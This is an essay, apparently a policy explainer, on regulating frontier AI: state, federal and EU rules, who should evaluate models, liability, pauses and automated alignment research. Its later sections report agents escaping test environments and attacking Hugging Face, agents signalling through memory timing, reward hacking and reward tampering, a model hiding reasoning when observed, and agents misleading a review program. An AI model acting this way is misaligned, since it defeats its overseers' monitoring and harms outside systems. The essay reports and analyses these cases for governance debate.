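States have moved faster than Congress, though mostly to require disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's summary of the new rules, *United States*. An earlier version of the California bill would have required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

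These laws don't require a company to wait for anyone's approval. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every seven minutes at its December sales rate. The state's November proposals would add monitors in the laboratories and an emergency shutdown power.

Federal law could strengthen the state rules or override them. As introduced, FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The June draft behind it would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws, and neither SAFE nor MONITOR would override stronger ones. Anthropic's draft would override certain state laws, including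 some in force in California. A company has good reason to prefer one set of auditors to several, and Illinois could meet that concern by accepting a federal audit at least as strict as its own.

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority much more power. Developers of models above its threshold of 10^25 operations must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They don't need approval before release, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for Anthropic would be about $2.4 billion at December's rate of sales. In May, EU negotiators postponed other parts of the Act but kept the framework for scrutinising the most powerful models, according to Jordamøn.

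The Commission can take a model off the European market, but it can't easily stop an American company from using that model in the United States. If the company never offered the model in Europe, the Commission might have no authority over it.

### Should the examiners work for the government?

Gottheimer's main argument for government examiners is that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them. The argument about clearances is strong for weapons, because an examiner may need classified information to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon would work. It is much weaker for a model that deceives its developers, since most of the evidence is in the company's own records.

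Private organisations have an advantage over government in recruiting auditors. Nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway. A non-profit like METR can compete for them without the government's pay limits and citizenship requirements. Government examiners would have to learn on the job, at least at first, and might rely on engineers at the company they were examining to explain what they were looking at.

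In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration had the authority to refuse approval of Boeing's 737 MAX, but too little knowledge of its own to use that authority well. It let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification work, partly because Boeing had the specialists. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that key officials hadn't understood how a new flight-control system worked.

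Private auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they audit pays them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, and it approved misleading accounts until Enron collapsed the next year. Anthropic's draft would forbid payments tied to an evaluation's outcome. That would help a little, but a company unhappy with its evaluator could still hire a more lenient one next time.

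A fairly simple remedy would be for the regulator to charge companies a fee and assign each one an evaluator from an approved list. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would be a step towards this, by giving accreditation and funding to an independent body. The list would need enough evaluators to meet demand. amuse on X imagines a market in which only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months, so that the shortage works like a ban. FRONTIER as introduced would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, check every year whether there were enough assessors.

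Government examiners would not be fully independent either, because under SAFE they would ultimately answer to a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss. According to CNA, Trump has called those who want to slow AI down "negative forces". A secretary might ignore a warning because the president wanted the model released. Congress could make this harder by requiring evaluators to send their findings to Congress and the secretary at the same time, and by requiring the secretary to explain any decision to overrule the evaluators.

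In 2023 Demis Hassabis told the Guardian that international oversight of AI could start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research, and that the world might one day need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to audit AI. Such an agency could set common standards and would be less exposed to pressure from one president. But the atomic agency can't close a reactor. Its inspectors report violations, and governments decide what to do.

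Congress can use both kinds of examiner. Private evaluators chosen by a regulator could do most of the technical work, and cleared officials could run the weapons tests. A public official should decide whether to block a model, under published rules and with a quick appeal to a court, because the decision could cost a company billions of dollars or expose the public to serious danger. SAFE comes closest to this arrangement, but if Congress keeps the 18-month delay, it will have to rely on private evaluators until at least the second half of 2028.

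## The case against central control of any kind

All the bills before Congress would let somebody hold back a model, a power some critics don't want anyone to have. These critics include free-market campaigners, computer scientists, security engineers and at least one chief executive. A few object to almost any rule written specifically for AI. Others would accept compulsory disclosure, or even audits, as long as officials didn't decide what companies may build.

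### Competition as a way of finding things out

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls markets a "discovery process". Nobody knows in advance which methods or uses of a general technology will prove valuable, so many companies try different things and customers abandon the failures. Officials who owned or directed the developers would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and a wrong choice would affect everyone. Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (such as public stakes). He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. In an earlier study, the R Street Institute (2023) also gave professional bodies a large part in setting ethical norms and drawing attention to risks.

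The American telephone network is a good example for opponents of central control. For decades AT&T, a regulated monopoly, could stop customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines. The Federal Communications Commission struck down the ban in 1968, which opened the way for independent makers of answering machines and modems.

This is a strong argument against a single national project, but a weaker one against audits. An auditor who checks whether a company monitors its agents doesn't choose the company's products, although the cost of the audit may hurt small companies more than large ones.

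Competition also puts pressure on safety. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the releases on time. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) had predicted that laboratories would underinvest in safety because they compete fiercely and are unlikely to bear the full social cost of any harm.

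### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a different case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. A "normal" technology, in their sense, can still be important. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that AI might matter as much as electricity, but that its effects would take decades because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most didn't rearrange production around them until the 1920s. In Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, a columnist makes the same point about banking, writing that AI may solve famous problems in mathematics but his bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer.

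Criminals can misuse AI without waiting for institutions such as banks to reorganise, so Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about misuse. They want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, compares resilience with restriction. They call a measure more "extraordinary" the more it rests on predicted harm, restricts people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The Commerce Department's private letter to Anthropic in June would meet all three criteria. An audit law passed by Congress would at least go through normal lawmaking.

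Narayanan and Kapoor consider restriction brittle because rivals can match frontier models within months. To keep a dangerous capability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to private ones. It would face similar demands with every new technology. They recall that the US government once put export controls on encryption software, proposed back doors into private messages and criminally investigated a programmer. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

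Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to uranium is weak for future frontier models, which need scarce chips. It is stronger for existing capabilities, which others can reproduce more cheaply every year. Restricting those capabilities might gain only a few months, but that delay is worthwhile if defenders use it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. They think voluntary testing before release could help defenders prepare, and they list audit requirements among the measures that both sides of the debate support.

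### Stronger defences and open models

Defenders have already adapted to one kind of superhuman hacking tool, the fuzzer, which feeds huge numbers of strange inputs to a piece of software to see what breaks it. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one. They have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than an attacker does. Narayanan and Kapoor would bring AI-assisted testing to hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies, and pay independent experts who report flaws in these systems.

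They would also make biological attacks harder to carry out. A would-be attacker with good advice from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders, and governments could track dangerous materials. Trusted experts could try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find the gaps. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

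The July break-in gives this position some support. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion with AI-assisted defences, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). But Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the company couldn't use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic and had to turn to Chinese ones. Limits meant for attackers can therefore leave defenders with worse tools. Nvidia responded by launching the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which more than 40 organisations promise to develop and share open security tools. Nvidia gains from wider use of open models because it sells chips to people who run them.

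Resilience takes time, however. If an open-weight model matched the frontier after six months and a hospital needed 18 months to replace vulnerable equipment, the hospital would be exposed for a year. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their approach needs funding, early warnings and cooperation between agencies, and that the federal government isn't known for doing these things well. They also recall that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites before defences improved. A society can recover from such outages much more easily than from an engineered pandemic.

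### Was the break-in just bad engineering?

Gary McGraw blames the July incident on OpenAI's engineers more than on its agents. He has co-written eight books on security and a report listing 81 risks of large language models, according to Farrow, so he doesn't think the technology is harmless. He called the test environment "very badly engineered", The Indian Express reports, and objects to saying that models escape or lie, because he holds the people who built and deployed them responsible for any harm.

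Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that the story of rogue agents lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its models look unstoppable. There is plenty of evidence of carelessness. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* quotes TechCrunch's finding that OpenAI had misconfigured a supposedly isolated system, which let it reach the internet, and adds that Hugging Face had left a production database vulnerable.

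But ordinary software wouldn't have looked for a way out of the same badly built environment. These agents found a previously unknown vulnerability and used it. OpenAI itself concluded that both alignment and security had failed, and the two explanations are compatible. McGraw's diagnosis is also a weak argument against regulation. Governments have building codes because some builders build carelessly, and other AI companies also had testing failures in 2026.

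McGraw wants regulators to make companies disclose their models' architecture, training data and testing methods, but not to decide what the companies build. He does not trust embedded evaluators, whom he compares to cult members reporting on their own cult. Disclosure would let many more people look for problems, though full details of an architecture could also help competitors and spies.

Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, worries that companies will hide failures if reporting them automatically leads to punishment or a shutdown. But purely voluntary reporting also lets companies keep failures quiet. Platformer points out that nobody required OpenAI to publish so much detail about the break-in. If its agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, no outside victim could have raised the alarm.

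Pilots who accidentally break a rule can generally avoid a penalty by reporting it to a confidential NASA system within ten days. An AI law could strike a similar compromise by requiring prompt reports and going easier on companies that make them, while punishing concealment.

### Are the companies' warnings self-serving?

Palantir's Alex Karp suspects that AI companies want the state to rescue them from lawsuits. In a September interview reported in NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*, he said that anyone who builds something capable of destroying a tenth of the world should face civil and criminal liability. He argued that a company with unlimited liability would have no option but to ask the government to take it over. His argument makes some legal sense, because people suing the federal government for negligence can't win punitive damages or challenge most policy decisions.

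However, Il Foglio notes that neither Amodei nor Altman has used the word "nationalisation", and Karp wasn't sure the government should take the companies over. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR CEO Alex Karp Calls For AI Accountability* reports his argument that businesses can protect their data and ideas by combining open models with an application layer. Palantir makes that kind of software, so Karp also has a commercial interest in the argument.

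Other critics suspect different motives. The AI researcher Eli David claimed in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were delaying their share listings to avoid revealing their losses, and that a slowdown would save them the cost of training new models. He was wrong about Anthropic, which went public two months later, but OpenAI still hasn't listed. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* raises the concern, as Altman himself has, that a slowdown would keep challengers out.

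The venture capitalist David Sacks said that laboratories with frightening unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission, and should stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic. Anthropic has since delayed its next model by at least several weeks, which partly answers his criticism. Some warnings also come from people with less to gain, such as Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic over the danger.

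In The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, former UNESCO official Gabriela Ramos suspects that Amodei may be trying to pre-empt regulation, but she welcomes his appeal and wants a public body to do the oversight. Her conclusion makes more sense than dismissing the danger just because AI companies are warning about it.

Trump's preference for self-policing is hard to reconcile with any of these suspicions, because the White House Accord lets the companies hire their own auditors. His administration also hasn't consistently let them police themselves, as Anthropic found in June.

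### Which doubts about AI have held up?

Some sceptics have revised their views of what AI can do. The researcher Andrej Karpathy said in autumn 2025 that agents didn't work, then changed his mind within months, according to The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly…*. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that agents can work almost autonomously on certain tasks for very long periods. The view that models only repeat known answers is also hard to defend now that OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts with claimed resolutions of 377 open questions in mathematics, even if some of the proofs turn out to be wrong.

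The objection that the dangers are hypothetical has also weakened somewhat. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California safety bill partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. No such disaster has happened yet, but Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, calls the July break-in the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and carried out.

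Other doubts remain reasonable. The programmer George Hotz thinks language models will never truly be able to code. That looks increasingly unlikely, but he may well be right that their mistakes are getting harder to spot. Karpathy agrees that the code is often bloated and brittle. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* listed a new essay on two case studies, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Newport says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligence, and nothing in 2026 has settled whether he is right.

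The arguments about competition, state power, resilience and slow adoption don't depend on these doubts. On adoption, *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* observes that models that improve quickly still have to get through courts, regulations and old computer systems before they can automate the economy. But slow adoption is reassuring mainly about jobs, because a model can do harm before anyone adopts it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing and had no customers.

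### What could a victim win in court?

Liability appeals to people who dislike regulators because it punishes harm without requiring permission in advance. A lawsuit by Hugging Face against OpenAI would be a fairly easy test because OpenAI both built and ran the agents involved. Nobody can sue the agents themselves, which have no legal personality or money.

Hugging Face would probably claim negligence. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it reasonable care, failed to take that care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Federal anti-hacking law also allows private lawsuits, but it generally requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. Product liability would be a poor fit because OpenAI had never sold the main model involved.

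The duty of care could be an early obstacle. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so Hugging Face would have a stronger claim if it could show damage to its property.

It would have good evidence of carelessness. Besides the employees' warnings, The Stack cites a Financial Times report that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the chance and size of the harm it would prevent. If OpenAI could have removed a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss by spending $1 million on extra monitoring, it would have accepted an expected loss of $10 million to save $1 million, which looks negligent.

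OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face's poor security contributed to the loss. If a jury put 20% of the blame on Hugging Face, the company would typically lose 20% of its damages.

The size of the award would be the bigger disappointment. Marcus expects high punitive damages, but the break-in did little economic harm, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If Hugging Face proved a loss of $1 million and won nine times that in punitive damages, the total of $10 million would be less than OpenAI spends on computing in two hours.

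Most other cases would be harder.

| What happens | Whom the victim might sue | Why the claim might fail |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's agent deletes a stranger's records | The customer or the developer | Each blames the other, and only they have the logs |
| A criminal uses an open-weight model to attack a hospital | The criminal or the developer | The criminal is abroad, and a court blames the crime rather than the model |
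| Agents from several companies disrupt a market together | All the companies | Nobody can show whose agent caused which loss |

#### When the damage exceeds the company's value

Liability fails most badly for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $1.25 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $12.5 billion. A $20 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for the public, but it would cost the shareholders more than it saved them. The victims would also receive far less than $1.25 trillion, because the company's shares would collapse, and if the disaster killed most people there would be no lawsuit.

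Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, since insurers could charge careless companies more. But insurers can go bankrupt too, and may not want to cover AI companies. In Futurism's *A Grim Truth Is Emerging in Employers' AI Experiments*, the head of an AI coding company says that insurers already won't cover errors in AI-written code, though he gives no evidence.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed another remedy, in which courts could award large punitive damages for small accidents that might easily have been catastrophes. The July break-in would be a good candidate. Companies would then pay for taking the risk while they still had the money, but courts would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen and relax their usual limits on punitive damages.

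### Why people want regulation as well

Supporters of regulation usually want it alongside lawsuits, to prevent disasters for which a lawsuit would come too late. American nuclear operators, for example, have to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide about $16 billion for an accident, but they also need a licence and have inspectors on site.

Regulation would also make liability work better, because a victim needs records to prove negligence and a law could require companies to keep them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues against waiting for proof of harm before regulating, since that proof may not be available until governments require companies to investigate and disclose risks. *Radical Optionality* accepts that the market gives companies some reasons to be careful, but warns that delaying regulation has its own risks.

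Chris Parker, a colleague of Laseter's, suggests learning from product recalls, because companies sometimes find defects that neither customers nor regulators can see. American carmakers can be sued over a crash, but they must also report safety defects within five working days, and the government can order a recall. The same arrangement could work for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but any official check on an open-weight model would have to come before its release.

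## Would extra time make AI safer?

Supporters of halts and speed limits hope to prevent failures by giving researchers more time, but they disagree about how much is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. People who want a halt usually want longer. In 2023, Yudkowsky called six months far too little. ControlAI proposes 20 years, and MIRI sets no end date.

Others doubt that researchers would learn much about safety by waiting. OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive models and learning from what goes wrong. On this view, engineers learn how to make AI safe by building it, so a pause would stop that learning.

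Amodei compares slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The incidents of 2026 support him, since researchers in 2023 could not have studied behaviour like the attack on Hugging Face, which no model could have planned then. But if researchers learned so little about today's models from those of 2023, they may learn just as little about a superintelligence from today's models, which would be a good reason to doubt that a short delay would make AI safer.

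### How much delay does a slowdown buy?

The length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, has been doubling about every four months. If this continues, it will grow about eightfold in a year. A one-year halt would delay that growth by a year. Halving the pace for two years would also provide one extra year, because models would make only one year's normal progress in that time. The table assumes that models start with eight-hour tasks and that progress returns to its old rate after a halt.

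| Policy | Task length after one year | After two years | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 64 hours | 512 hours | None |
| Two-week halt | 59 hours | 473 hours | Two weeks |
| One-year halt, then the old pace | 8 hours | 64 hours | One year |
| Half pace for two years | 23 hours | 64 hours | One year |

Although the last two policies reach the same point, a halt would give researchers a year with existing models, then only four months for each later doubling. At half pace, they would have eight months for every doubling and would keep seeing newer models. The halt looks better if researchers already have more evidence than they have had time to analyse, while half pace looks better if the next models will fail in new ways.

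These numbers don't measure danger. A model that can do tasks eight times as long could be much more than eight times as dangerous if it crossed some threshold, such as being able to copy itself and keep running outside the laboratory.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pauses

Both companies paused some, but never all, of their own work in 2026, which gives some evidence of what a few weeks can achieve.

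| When | Company | What it stopped or undid | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded recent training of Claude Mythos Preview | Three days of training lost |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement-learning environments | About a month |
| Summer, after the July break-in | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
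| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | Until at least January |

Fortune (2026) reported that both companies traced part of the trouble to their reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with a program that scores the model's attempts. If a model can score well by cheating, training will reward it for cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking.

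Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February, during the training of Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the training environments and resumed training.

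By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which can teach a model to leave things out of that reasoning. So in April it froze all changes to its environments and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as rewards for cheating or tasks that didn't work, and returned them to use only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

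An experiment suggests that this month was well spent. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a scoring program. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. Anthropic was testing its own models, and training only on faulty environments is an extreme case. Still, the experiment is fairly direct evidence that removing such environments reduces a serious risk.

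Anthropic learned something important about safety by retraining a model of a kind it already had. This weakens the argument that researchers must build ever more capable models to learn about safety. Laboratories could do many such experiments during a halt on larger models, if the law allowed them.

The repairs didn't fix everything, because human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms and faulty environments stayed in use. Anthropic thinks such gaps may have contributed to the intrusions it disclosed in July. In September it admitted that its pre-release checks hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, and called the subject "unsettled science".

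#### OpenAI's two rounds

OpenAI spent its summer pause mostly on containment and monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and other internal systems. Monitoring had concentrated on the work OpenAI considered most dangerous, but would now cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

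This was expensive, but OpenAI already knew how to do much of it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, judging from later tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July break-in. The company had protected its research models less well than the models its customers used. Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued during the pause, according to Fortune (2026). Experts told the magazine that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. At this year's average rate, OpenAI spends that much on computing in less than three hours.

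OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra six days later (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The restarted run was for later versions of Astra. In a simulation modelled on the July test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of attempts without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for Astra's behaviour, so the pause can explain little of this large improvement.

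Astra may also have known it was being tested. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), of the podcast 80,000 Hours, says it recognised about half of its safety tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She also says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe.

The new containment lasted 23 days. On 20 September OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and stopped training again. This time it had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In one test, supposedly isolated agents exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing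 of a processor's memory.

OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. Its models now practise on stored copies of web pages, as The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains. The second pause was three days shorter than the first but produced a stronger safeguard, perhaps because OpenAI had by then accepted that its agents would keep finding ways out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

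OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its instructions. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

A week after that release, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies had described a widening gap between what the best models can do and what humans can control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that the most advanced internal systems reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. The accounts are anonymous, but they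 suggest that the pauses improved security much more than alignment. Patching a network takes days or weeks, but nobody knows how long it will take to train a model that can be trusted without the network controls.

A company also needs people who can use the extra time. When OpenAI announced its summer pause, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who had worked on safety or alignment had recently left, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

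### Could AI do the safety research?

A year of delay would be worth much more if AI systems could do several years' worth of safety research in that time. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this in August on ten known problems, including deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests).

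For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open-weight model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the trained model. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use any of the test questions.

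The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% on a test closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve scores on three to five tests at once. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root, so a method that achieved nothing on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

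On all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human safety researchers had each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

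The comparison was unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its lead was probably luck. Monitors also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts produced a winning method.

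A smaller experiment was closer to what a frontier company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the improved version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet was optimising for this audit, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

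Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so experiments to study it would take days too. In a year, one team could run about 17,500 half-hour experiments one after another, but only about 120 three-day ones. With enough chips, it could run more of them in parallel, but each round would still take three days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, even with automated researchers. This is a strong argument for delay, because researchers who think faster would still have to wait for the experiments to finish.

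*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research has no clear right answer, so AI agents doing it could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer could then be confident in a misaligned model, even if the agents were honest. Amodei, quoted in thezvi, calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but says developers may not be able to trust its work. Human experts would have to check the important results, which would probably take much of any extra year.

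How much of this work could continue during a halt would depend on the halt's wording. The Sanders–Casar pause would probably allow the experiments on small models but not the retraining of Opus 4.8, if that model is above the pause's threshold. MIRI's draft treaty would allow both. Researchers would lose some of the benefit of the extra time if a halt stopped them from retraining the models they most need to understand.

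### Would progress jump when the halt ended?

Opponents of a halt often point to an "overhang". While nobody is training larger models, factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas. When the halt ends, a developer can use all of them at once, and progress jumps.

The computing used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4. If the number of chips available for a single run kept growing at that rate during a two-year halt, it would be 16 times as large at the end. If better methods also halved the computing needed for the same result each year, that result would take a quarter as much by the end. The first run after the halt could then be equivalent to one with 64 times the computing of the last run before it.

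The overhang wouldn't put developers further ahead than if they had never stopped, because they would have reached the same level after two years anyway. But without the halt, they would have built and tested several generations of models on the way, and losing those should worry anyone who, like MacAskill, trusts small steps. The halt would also delay later models by much less than two years if developers caught up with the old trend within months of resuming.

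How large the jump could be depends on what the halt covers.

| What stops for two years | Growth in chips for one run | Gain from better methods | Largest possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 16 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| Large runs and production of training chips | None | 4 times | 4 times |
| Large runs, training chips and research on training methods | None | None | None |

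The Sanders–Casar pause belongs in the first row unless Congress also limits chips or data centres. Fithian and Holliday's plan for inference-only chips is close to the second, and MIRI's treaty aims for the third. The real jumps would probably be smaller, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training, and researchers would find it harder to improve training methods without large experiments. But demand for existing AI could keep chip sales growing, and most of those chips could be switched to training later.

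A regulator could also end the halt gradually. If it doubled the permitted size of a training run every six months, developers would have to wait two years before they could use 16 times as many chips. They could still use the fourfold gain from better methods immediately, because the limit applies only to the number of operations.

The overhang argument hardly applies to the pauses of 2026, which were too short to build up much overhang. The more serious problem for a company that pauses alone is that its competitors keep going. Rodriguez points out that a month's pause sets a company back about a month today, but could set it back several months once a rival has AI doing all its research.

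The argument applies most strongly when only release is delayed. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping future models inside the companies. If the companies kept training and using them internally, development wouldn't slow, and the public could face a sudden jump in capability when a model was released. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

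### What would show that the time is being used well?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing means giving laboratories as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios. Counting safety staff or published papers wouldn't show whether a company was meeting those standards, especially now that AI agents can produce hundreds of papers.

A better sign would be that auditors could predict how models behave. Before a company used a new model internally, auditors could write down how often they expected it to break its instructions, then compare that forecast with what the monitors recorded over the next three months. Anthropic's checks failed this kind of test in the summer. If forecasts were accurate for two or three generations of models in a row, including for rare and serious behaviour, that would be good evidence that researchers understood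 the models better.

Another test could build on Anthropic's work with a deliberately misaligned model. A company could give outside auditors ten models, five of them trained to misbehave, without revealing which. An auditor who guessed would classify about half correctly. If auditors improved from six correct out of ten to nine, they would have learned something useful, though planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

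OpenAI could repeat its September exercise with newer agents and the same amount of computing. If the agents found fewer ways out each time, containment would be improving faster than the models' ability to defeat it. Anthropic could publish the share of its training environments that fail review, using the standard it applied in April, when over 10% failed. Chen and colleagues could check whether their fixes still work after months of further reinforcement learning, which matters more for a frontier model than another high score on the same tests.

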